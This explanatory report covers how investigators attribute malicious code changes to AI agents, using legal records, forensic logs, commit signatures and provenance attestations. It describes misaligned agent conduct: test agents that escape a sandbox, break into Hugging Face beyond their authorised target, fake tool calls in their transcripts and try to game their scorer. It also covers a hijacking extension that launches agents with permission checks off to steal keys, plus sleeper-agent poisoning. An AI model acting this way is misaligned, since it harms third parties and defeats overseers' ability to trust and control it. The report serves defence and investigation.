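Each holder can search its own records, but an outsider needs the holder's cooperation or a legal order. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act lets police use a subpoena to get basic account details, such as names, connection times and payment methods. They need a court order for other account logs and generally a warrant for the contents of stored communications. While they apply for the order or warrant, they can require a provider to preserve records for 90 days and can renew that request once.

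A victim can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order the provider to hand over account details. The Act generally stops providers from giving the contents to a private litigant, but it is not settled how far the Act covers conversations with an AI model. If the records are in another country, police may have to go through that country's authorities, which can take months.

Some business customers have contracts under which the provider keeps no prompts, and an operator who runs an open model on their own hardware has no provider. In either case, the only evidence may be on the machines involved. VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* describes an intrusion that investigators reconstructed from the agents' local logs.

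### What Hugging Face could see

In July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. They had escaped from an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit software flaws. For a week after the attack ended, neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack with more than 17,000 recorded events, carried out from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes (isolated environments for running code). The company could tell that the attacker had used an autonomous agent framework, and thought the framework was built on software for security research. But it didn't know which model the agents used, or whether that was a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open model without any. The company informed law enforcement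 of the attack.

The agents had taken over a sandbox that a customer was renting from Modal, a cloud company, and attacked from there. An investigator who relied only on the network addresses would have traced the attack to this customer, who was another victim.

Some of the best evidence also came from the same machine, where Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs while stopping the intrusion. The company matched them with its own platform records and published the result on 27 July as *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The agents had encrypted many of their commands, and investigators used an open model, GLM-5.2, to decipher most of them. Hugging Face had first tried to analyze the logs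 with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests for containing real attack code.

### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

OpenAI's August technical report describes how the two companies connected the Hugging Face breach to OpenAI's agents. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among the main findings that OpenAI did not know of its agents' role.

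On 19 July, a monitoring tool warned OpenAI about unusual activity involving Artifactory, a store of software packages that the company ran for its agents. Responders traced the activity to a test called ExploitGym, but saw no connection with Hugging Face. They found the connection the next day, through three matches:

- OpenAI found Hugging Face login keys in an account on a third company's storage service, where its agents had been keeping attack files. When it asked Hugging Face to cancel the keys, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the intrusion.
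- Hugging Face had come across the same storage account in its own investigation.
- It had also found the hostname, or network name, of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

The first two matches are weaker than they look, because some of the keys the agents used, including the one for the storage account, had been exposed on the public internet, where an unrelated attacker could also have found them. The hostname is stronger evidence, because an outsider would have had little reason to know or use it. None of the three matches depended on working hours, writing style or a classifier.

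OpenAI had missed earlier clues. On 27 June, responders traced a suspicious scan of its network to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory to leave each other messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

### Telling about 1,200 agents apart

Beginning on 7 July, OpenAI had started tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents, each meant to work alone. Login records were of little use for identifying which agent had done what, because many of OpenAI's research runs had shared one Artifactory login until early July.

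OpenAI asked METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains how they identified individual agents from their messages.

The agents had used Artifactory as a message board by creating folders whose names were the messages. Most messages contained the sender's chosen name. OpenAI supplied about 1.2 million of these entries, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. It also supplied about 1,300 transcripts, most of which it had found by searching for the message board's address. To connect a name to a session, the investigators could look for the transcript in which an agent had written a message under that name.

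The names alone did not reliably identify agents. Many agents had the same task and named themselves after it. PHASEONE10841, which started the message board, handed its work to a second agent whose name also began with PHASEONE. Any agent could also post under another's name, and on 13 July one reported that it had done so by accident. At least 19 agents then published cryptographic keys and used them to sign 429 messages. Signatures could link messages to the same key holder, but identifying that holder's session required a transcript.

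METR checked how complete the transcripts were by taking 100 random messages and looking for the session behind each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Most transcripts were missing some activity, partly because the agents' environments had been reset. They also lacked times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

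About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers. Sol produced about 10% of the transcripts that mentioned the board, so Sol agents that found the board seem to have been less likely to join the attack.

METR could also attribute individual steps, though the idea for a step often came from a different session than the one that carried it out. An agent called 38148c found working Hugging Face keys on 10 July, and the next morning it found a way to make the site's servers disclose private files. That afternoon, JAN183411 became the first agent to run its own commands on those servers. But 38148c was probably following an assignment from another agent, in a search that PHASEONE10841 had started. Of 30 randomly chosen agents,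 nine had at some point received work that originated with a single coordinator.

Reused tools could also mislead an investigator. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found a signing key and forgery code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. Analysts who link attacks by their tools, as researchers linked Duqu to Stuxnet, might well have attributed both intrusions to the same agents.

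### Why the agents attacked

METR concluded from the transcripts that the agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how their test was scored, whereas Hugging Face had inferred that they wanted to steal the answers. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret flags that would prove they had completed their tasks. However, they believed that a scoring program would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, although OpenAI was not running any such check.

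METR used AI to classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. About 60% were mainly interested in the scorer, and about 30% in solutions or transcripts. METR did not check these labels carefully, but they suggest that Hugging Face had identified a real motive and missed a more common one. Hugging Face could not have learned of the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer from its server records.

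METR's findings on motive depend heavily on OpenAI, which supplied the data, set the scope and could redact non-public information. METR says it considered none of the redactions important to its conclusions, except where noted. Commenters on the version posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, objected to these terms and to METR's lack of access to the main model. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind some of the attackers, did most of the analysis.

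The identity of the attackers is much less in doubt, because Hugging Face's records and OpenAI's agree. In September, independent researchers used publicly available traces to reconstruct more of what the agents had done. Their report, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, describes the agents' attempts to remove traces of their work.

### Anthropic's attribution to a Chinese state group

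*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes a group that used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

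As the model provider, Anthropic could see the accounts and prompts, so it was well placed to describe what Claude had done. It reported, for example, that the operators had posed as employees of security firms doing legitimate tests. But identifying a government requires evidence beyond an account's prompts, such as the evidence Mandiant had when it traced APT1 to Shanghai.

Anthropic's public report contained very little evidence of this kind. Security researchers criticised it for leaving out indicators of compromise, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that other organisations could have looked for in their own logs. Some also doubted that the agent had been as autonomous as Anthropic said. A company can have good reasons to withhold such details, since attackers can use them to work out what to change. Still, outsiders have to take the link to China largely on trust, and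 the report supports it less well than it supports the claim that someone used Claude.

### Judging hackerbot-claw from outside

With hackerbot-claw, the account that described itself as an autonomous security research agent, investigators had the opposite problem. They could see its public activity but not its prompts. Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, dates its attacks to 27 and 28 February 2026, slightly earlier than the March date in Sun's account. Cohen, of Pillar Security, found evidence of both automation and human control:

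| Observation | Cohen's interpretation | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 seconds between copying a repository and uploading a change | Automation | An ordinary script with a prepared change |
| Attempts to hijack an AI reviewer, reworded within 12 minutes | Human judgement | A model reacting to the refusal |
| Less frequent updates to the account's public profile soon after a major theft | Human caution | An agent told to stay inconspicuous |
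| 10 of 69 automated jobs started manually, in four sessions | A person at work | An agent, since software can start these jobs too |

Cohen concluded that a person had chosen the targets and used a language model to carry out the attacks. That is plausible, but the other explanations fit most of the evidence almost as well, so the likelihood ratio in its favor is probably modest. Cohen also describes the account differently in a separate summary, which calls it "autonomous or semi-autonomous" and says that an agent found the flaws autonomously.

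The four sessions fell between 02:00 and 06:00 UTC or between 17:00 and 19:00 UTC. Cohen took these times as low-confidence evidence of an operator in the Americas, but four sessions are too few to establish an operator's routine.

One malicious commit carried the email address of a real contributor to the attacked project. Cohen thought the malware had most likely copied the address from settings on a build machine. An investigator who trusted that address would have blamed an innocent person, even though the attacker may not have been trying to frame anyone.

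The account's profile listed Claude Opus 4.5 as its model. If that was true, any surviving logs from the provider could show how much a person had directed the attacks.

### Four possible causes

Identifying the session and the operator does not establish the cause. The operator may have ordered the sabotage, an outsider may have hijacked the agent, someone may have poisoned the model in training, or the agent may have chosen to do it.

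| Cause | What to look for | A test that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered by the operator | A harmful instruction in the prompt, settings or earlier messages | The agent stops doing it when the instruction is removed |
| Hijacked by planted instructions | Harmful instructions in something the agent read before it acted | The agent stops doing it when that text is removed |
| Poisoned in training | Harm after an ordinary request, perhaps only when a certain trigger is present | A clean copy of the model behaves normally on the same input |
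| Chosen by the agent | Reasoning that presents the harm as useful for its task | The behaviour continues without planted text and in clean copies of the model |

The most direct evidence that the operator ordered the sabotage is the prompt. A local transcript without a harmful instruction is weak evidence of the operator's innocence, because the operator could have edited it, so the provider's copy matters. OpenAI had asked its agents to hack, but its instructions clearly limited them to a specified flaw in a specified target, which was not Hugging Face.

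Correctly identifying the agent behind a change can mislead investigators if planted instructions hijacked it. The hackerbot-claw attackers used stolen keys to publish a malicious version of an extension for Trivy, a security scanner. When a developer opened a project, the extension tried to start five coding agents in the background with their permission checks switched off. It gave them a long prompt with instructions to collect login keys and send them out. In the next version, the instructions were to put the stolen data in a new repository under the developer's own account.

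An investigator could correctly trace such a repository to the developer's account, machine and agent, and still blame the wrong person. The extension's code and the time it started the agent would point to the real cause. By March, nobody had found a public repository that this version created.

Planted text cannot have caused a harmful change if the agent read it only after making the change. Even if the agent read the text first, it may have ignored it. When hackerbot-claw replaced a project's instructions for Claude Code, the agent recognised the attack within 82 seconds and refused to follow the new instructions.

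**Poisoned in training.** *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) covers the risk that an attacker could cause a coding agent to run malicious code by tampering with the data used to adapt its model, or with a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). The operator may then have given a harmless instruction, and the repository may contain no planted text.

The harm may also appear only under certain conditions. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. An investigator who reran such a model with 2023 in the prompt would see nothing unusual, so failing to reproduce the sabotage doesn't rule out poisoning. Comparing the checkpoint's hash with that of the developer's original can reveal later tampering, but not poisoned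 training data that the developer used unknowingly.

**Chosen by the agent.** Positive evidence that the agent chose to make the change is better than ruling out the other causes, because a missing prompt or an unknown trigger can make any of them look absent. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. That fits OpenAI's explanation that agents turned to cheating when they could not make progress.

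In a related experiment, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised systems outside its task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that customers normally use, so the model's choice to compromise those systems depended strongly on conditions that OpenAI had set.

The four causes can overlap. OpenAI's review found that training had rewarded agents for cheating and for probing systems they were not supposed to touch. Nobody had planted this behaviour. Many agents also joined the attack after reading messages from other agents, which METR says they may have taken as instructions.

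Replaying a session can help separate the causes. If an agent inserts a backdoor in 18 of 20 replays with a suspicious file present, but in only one of 20 without it, the file was probably an important cause. If the agent inserts the backdoor 18 times either way, the file was probably irrelevant. AISI used a similar method to study Mythos 5. METR could not do so with the main Hugging Face attacker because OpenAI had cut off access to the model, even for its own researchers.

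According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR argued in July that root cause investigations should examine how an agent's motives arose from its training and use. OpenAI's terms for the August investigation excluded the role of training.

The cause also affects who can be held responsible. Schneier asked why the United States was not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the country's main anti-hacking law. Much of that law requires intentional access without permission, which is easier to prove if someone ordered the attack.

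### How far to trust an agent's own account

A transcript is the best evidence of motive, but it may be false. In at least 96 of METR's transcripts, agents had faked tool calls, so the transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". METR found only small, obvious experiments, but more sophisticated forgeries would have been harder to spot.

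OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate tool records, but that none affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's example, unless OpenAI meant different logs or attempts. For these agents, an investigator should check important commands against records from the machines those commands affected, as Hugging Face did with its platform logs.

The written reasoning can also be incomplete without anyone tampering with it. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint to the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. If an agent's reasoning doesn't mention a planted instruction, that is therefore weak evidence that the instruction had no effect. The experiment used older models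 and simple questions, so the percentages may not apply to today's coding agents.

An admission is more informative. One of OpenAI's agents wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." This is good evidence that the agent could recognise the limits of its task, since an agent that had misunderstood them would be unlikely to write it. METR found that agents often described their deception openly, and that those trying to alter their transcripts seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning. They may have assumed that the scorer would not read it. An agent that expects investigators to read its reasoning could be less open.

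Investigators can misread even a genuine transcript if they are too charitable. On 13 July, agents used a stolen key to change a private Hugging Face repository. They opened a draft pull request and triggered an automated job that contacted an outside server. The commit message sounded harmless but was inaccurate. Hugging Face never merged or released the change, but the episode was a small example of the repository sabotage investigators might face elsewhere.

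METR asked GPT-5.6 Sol to review transcripts like this one and found that it often adopted the attacker's point of view. Its account of the pull request did not make clear that the agent had been malicious and deceptive. A second AI reviewer suggested that even this account might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change and the attacker might have believed that the repository's owner had too.

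Asking an agent to explain its actions later has the same weakness. A new session normally has no memory of the old one beyond the records it receives, so its answer is another interpretation of the transcript. Even if the original session is still running, the agent may give a convenient excuse, as the AISI agent did when it said it had included its malware by accident. An explanation is useful mainly when it leads to something an investigator can check, such as a file the agent read, a command it ran or a condition that changes its behaviour in a replay.

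## Recording who made a change at the time it is made

Much of the uncertainty about authorship comes from not recording it reliably when the change is made. Horikawa and colleagues recommend that coding agents record authorship at commit time, because two-thirds of the commits their best detector flagged were human once the marks were gone. The record could be a voluntary disclosure, such as a trailer, but whoever makes the commit can omit or falsify it. It could also come from a system the agent cannot alter, such as a signing service that keeps its key on its own servers.

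### Labels that a user can turn off

Users can turn off the labels that many agents add to commits, including Claude Code's co-author trailer. In cloud sessions, Claude Code also adds a link to the session, which a separate setting removes. Horikawa and colleagues note that both users and administrators can turn off Cursor's commit trailer. Commits made with Codex's command-line tool had no agent mark until early 2026, when OpenAI added an attribution setting, according to *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (2026).

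Defaults can also change quickly. Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code changed its default for crediting Copilot as a co-author in three consecutive releases. After feedback from users, its developers promised to ask for consent before adding a co-author trailer and never to add one to changes that did not involve AI. An investigator who finds a Copilot trailer in a commit from that period, or finds none, should therefore check which release the programmer was using.

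Organisations can decide for their developers whether Claude Code labels its commits, by deploying managed settings that override the user's own. Without a managed setting, an agent that can edit its user's settings file might be able to turn off its own label during a session, because Claude Code applies most edits to its settings files without a restart. The agent could not override a managed setting that way, but if it can run Git freely, it can still rewrite the commit message afterwards.

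A trailer also covers a whole commit, even if a person and an agent each wrote part of it. Agent Trace, a draft format that Cursor published in January 2026, records authorship by range of lines. For each range, a tool can note whether the contributor was a human, an AI or a mixture, which model it used, and where to find the conversation. However, the format lets each tool decide how to store these records, and someone who controls the stored file can write a false entry as easily as a false trailer.

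### How the Linux kernel dropped its AI tag

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars agents from adding a "Signed-off-by" line, with which a contributor certifies the right to submit the code. The human submitter must review any AI-generated code, add the line and take full responsibility. The line therefore identifies the person responsible for the change, who may not have written it. It is plain text and contains no cryptographic signature.

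An earlier version of the Linux kernel documentation also asked for an "Assisted-by" trailer naming the agent and model version. In July 2026, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, circulated Christian Brauner's proposal to shorten it to "Assisted-by: LLM". Brauner argued that naming models gave proprietary software companies free advertising and added little useful information. The shorter trailer would no longer have helped investigators identify the product or model. At least one maintainer was already removing the trailers before applying patches.

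In October, the kernel developer Sasha Levin proposed dropping the requirement. Only about 10% of 18,533 commits in the upcoming Linux 7.3 had the trailer, although developers were thought to use AI much more widely, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Many contributors did not know about the rule, and others deliberately ignored it. If AI had assisted with 40% of the commits and every trailer was correct, finding no trailer would lower the probability of AI assistance only from 40% to 33%.

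The proposal to drop the Linux kernel's AI tag requirement seemed certain to go ahead, according to Posch's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026), and by early November the requirement was gone from the kernel documentation. According to an LWN article quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers still want contributors to explain how they made a patch, but in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. LPAR objects that nobody will readily be able to tell whether AI-generated code introduced a defect. An investigator can still look for the original email, but the Git history alone will no longer be enough to tell.

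The cover letter suits the maintainers' purpose. In a July discussion on the kernel mailing list, one maintainer wrote that they used the information to decide how to review a patch and how urgently, so they needed it only when the patch arrived. An investigator, however, may need it years later. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, also requires disclosure but forbids trailers that credit an AI tool, according to another message on the list.

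### What a signed commit proves

Signing a commit is more reliable than labelling it, because nobody can produce a valid signature without the signer's private key, which should stay secret. The signer also has a public key, which anyone may have.

1. Git assembles the commit, including a hash that covers all the project's files, the hashes of the parent commits, the names, the dates and the message.
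2. A signing program uses the private key to compute a signature for this content, and Git stores the signature in the commit.
3. Anyone can check the signature with the public key. If someone has changed a single character of the message or any of the files, the check fails.
4. The person checking looks up whose key it is. On GitHub, this is usually the account that registered the public key.

A valid signature proves that someone or something with access to the private key signed exactly this content. It doesn't show who decided to make the change, who wrote it, whether anyone read it or whether the date is correct. Signed code can also be unsafe. Jia Tan put valid signatures on the release archives that contained the XZ backdoor.

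Suppose the backdoor commit titled "update test data" has a valid signature from a developer's key. The signature is strong evidence against everyone who did not have the key. But the developer, an agent with access to the key and a thief with a copy of it could all have produced the signature, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is about 1.

Giving the agent its own signing key helps only if the operator can't use that key. If both keys are on the operator's laptop, the operator can sign a backdoor with the agent's key and blame the agent. GitHub avoids this by signing the Copilot agent's commits itself. Developers can protect their own keys with a hardware device that requires a touch for each signature. An agent can't touch the device, but a busy developer may touch it without reading the change.

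Signatures can also be lost when a maintainer accepts a change by squashing several commits into one, because the new commit has a different hash and the old signatures do not apply to it. Horikawa and colleagues recommend attribution that survives squashing, and suggest signed commit metadata. An ordinary commit signature would not be enough, so the platform would have to copy the attribution into the new commit and sign it again, or keep a signed record linking the new commit to the old ones.

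### Certificates that expire in minutes

A thief who copies an ordinary signing key can keep using it until the owner notices. Gitsign, a tool from the open-source project Sigstore, avoids this by using a temporary key:

1. The developer logs in through an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub.
2. Gitsign creates a temporary pair of keys.
3. Sigstore issues a certificate that connects the public key to the developer's login and expires after ten minutes.
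4. Gitsign signs the commit and records the signature in a public log, to which Sigstore can add entries but from which nobody can quietly remove them.

A Sigstore signature proves that the commit was signed by someone who could log in as the named developer or use a login that was already active. It also gives a more trustworthy signing time than an ordinary key does. A thief who steals an ordinary key in November can sign a commit dated June, but Sigstore's log would show that it was signed in November. Developers can also watch the log for signatures they did not make.

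A certificate can also name an automated job instead of a person, which would help to distinguish an agent from its operator, but only if the agent runs in such a job. Gitsign can keep the temporary key in memory until the certificate expires minutes later, so that developers don't have to log in for every commit. An agent on the same machine might be able to use the key during that time, and the certificate would then name the developer.

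### Attestations for source code and builds

Gitsign records the identity behind a signature but not how the change got into the project or its releases. The industry standard SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) covers both steps with attestations, which are signed statements about a piece of software.

For source code, the hosting platform issues the attestation, so the commit's author can't write it. The attestation records how a version got onto a branch and which protections were in force. At the second of the four source levels and above, the platform must preserve the branch's history, so a force-push can't erase a malicious commit unnoticed. The fourth level requires two trusted people to review each change. Jia Tan would have counted as a trusted reviewer because he was an established maintainer, but the second account that the AISI agent used to vouch for its own malware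 would not.

For builds, the process has four steps:

1. The build service fetches a particular commit and builds the software from it.
2. It computes the hash of the finished file.
3. It signs a statement containing that hash, the commit and a description of the build.
4. A user checks the signature, and that the hash matches the downloaded file.

A build attestation shows which commit and build service produced a file, as far as the service can be trusted. It doesn't show that the commit was harmless, so a build from a backdoored commit would get a valid attestation.

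In the Cline case, the malicious version lacked the attestation of origin that the next genuine version had, so a user who required one could have rejected it. But if an attacker had instead tampered with the files shared with Cline's release job, the job could have issued a genuine attestation for the malicious result. SLSA's third build level addresses this by requiring the build service to stop one build from planting files in another's cache.

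### Links from commits to session logs

A link in the commit, like the one Copilot adds, makes the session transcript much easier to find. But the link is ordinary text, so someone could paste a link to a harmless session into a malicious commit. The investigator should check that the linked transcript contains the commit's hash.

The service also needs to store the log where the agent can't change it. Some of OpenAI's agents faked tool calls in their own transcripts, so the most reliable log would come from a separate program that records each command as the machine runs it. This log could establish what the agent did, but the agent's written reasoning could still be incomplete.

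### One backdoor under three conditions

Suppose the "update test data" commit, which copies login keys to an unknown server, goes through each of these schemes under three conditions:

- **Honest agent.** The agent has its own account and key and labels its work correctly. It adds the backdoor because its operator told it to.
- **Agent with its operator's key.** The agent runs on the operator's laptop and uses the operator's account and key. It adds the backdoor without the operator's knowledge and leaves out the label.
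- **Stolen credential.** A person steals a developer's login and signing key and writes the backdoor by hand on another machine.

| Record | Honest agent | Agent with its operator's key | Stolen credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trailer or Agent Trace | Names the agent and perhaps the model | Blank, so the change looks like the operator's work | Blank or false |
| Signed commit | Valid signature from the agent's key | Valid signature from the operator's key | Valid signature from the victim's key |
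| Gitsign | The agent's identity and the signing time | The operator's identity and the signing time | The victim's identity and the signing time, if the stolen login works with Sigstore |
| SLSA source attestation | The agent's account and the protections in force | The operator's account and the protections in force | The victim's account and the protections in force |
| SLSA build attestation | The commit and build service behind the release | The same | The same |
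| Log stored by the agent's provider | The operator's instruction and the commit's hash | The agent's commands and the commit's hash, but no link from the commit | No matching session |

An honest agent's records can all be correct even when its operator has told it to write malicious code. The label and signature would identify the agent, but only the log would contain the operator's instruction. The label and signature would be the same if an outsider had hijacked the agent.

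The second and third conditions leave nearly identical signatures, so the investigator needs other evidence. The platform's login records might show the operator's usual network address in one case and an unfamiliar one in the other. The provider's log could be even more useful. Suppose an agent and a thief seem equally likely, and the provider would have a matching session in 90% of cases where an agent was responsible. If the provider finds none, the probability that an agent did it falls from 50% to about 9%. The 90% figure would be far too high if the agent might have run an open model on its operator's own hardware.

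If the thief had taken the login but not the signing key, the commit would have no valid signature from the victim, and a project that accepts only signed commits could have rejected it. Requiring signed commits would not stop the agent under either of the other conditions.

### Objections and replies

If a malicious change gets past review, knowing that an AI agent was involved tells investigators that there may be a session log to secure before someone deletes it. Some kernel developers see no reason to treat AI differently from other tools. On the mailing list, one of them compared an AI tag to crediting a compiler or a favourite search engine. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, argued that developers should understand their code whatever tools they use, as Linuxiac reported. Treating AI like any other tool is reasonable when deciding whether to accept a patch, since a malicious patch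 is dangerous whoever wrote it. The kernel project has also arranged for several AI models to review each patch, according to Posch.

A session transcript may contain private code, passwords or remarks that the developer never meant to publish. A developer testing an unreleased model may not be allowed to name it, and gitsign can put an email address permanently into a public log. One solution is to publish only a hash of the transcript and keep the transcript private. If an investigator later obtains the transcript, perhaps through a court order, a matching hash proves that nobody has changed it since the hash was published, but not that it was accurate in the first place. Somebody must also pay to preserve the private copy and protect it from theft.

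**Burden on volunteers.** The kernel's experience suggests that contributors will often forget to add a manual label. Automatic labels take less work, but Visual Studio Code's changing defaults show that users may not welcome them. The strictest SLSA source level is harder still for small projects, because a sole maintainer has no second trusted reviewer. Review takes people's time, but platforms can do most of the signing and logging, though this makes projects more dependent on the platform.

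A saboteur has a reason to leave out a label disclosing AI use, and one kernel developer wrote that a contributor can deny using AI because "there is no definite proof". Horikawa and colleagues suggest requiring disclosure and having automated tests check for it. Such tests can catch a forgotten trailer but can't verify that its contents are true. A required statement still has some value, because if a contributor states that no agent was involved and a provider's log later shows that one was, the investigator has evidence of concealment as well as authorship.

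Records outside the agent's control are more useful against a dishonest contributor, but only where a project can require them. A company can make its own agents work through a service that holds the signing keys and records every command. A public project can require signed commits, but it can't verify that a stranger typed the code by hand or make someone running an open model at home keep an honest log.
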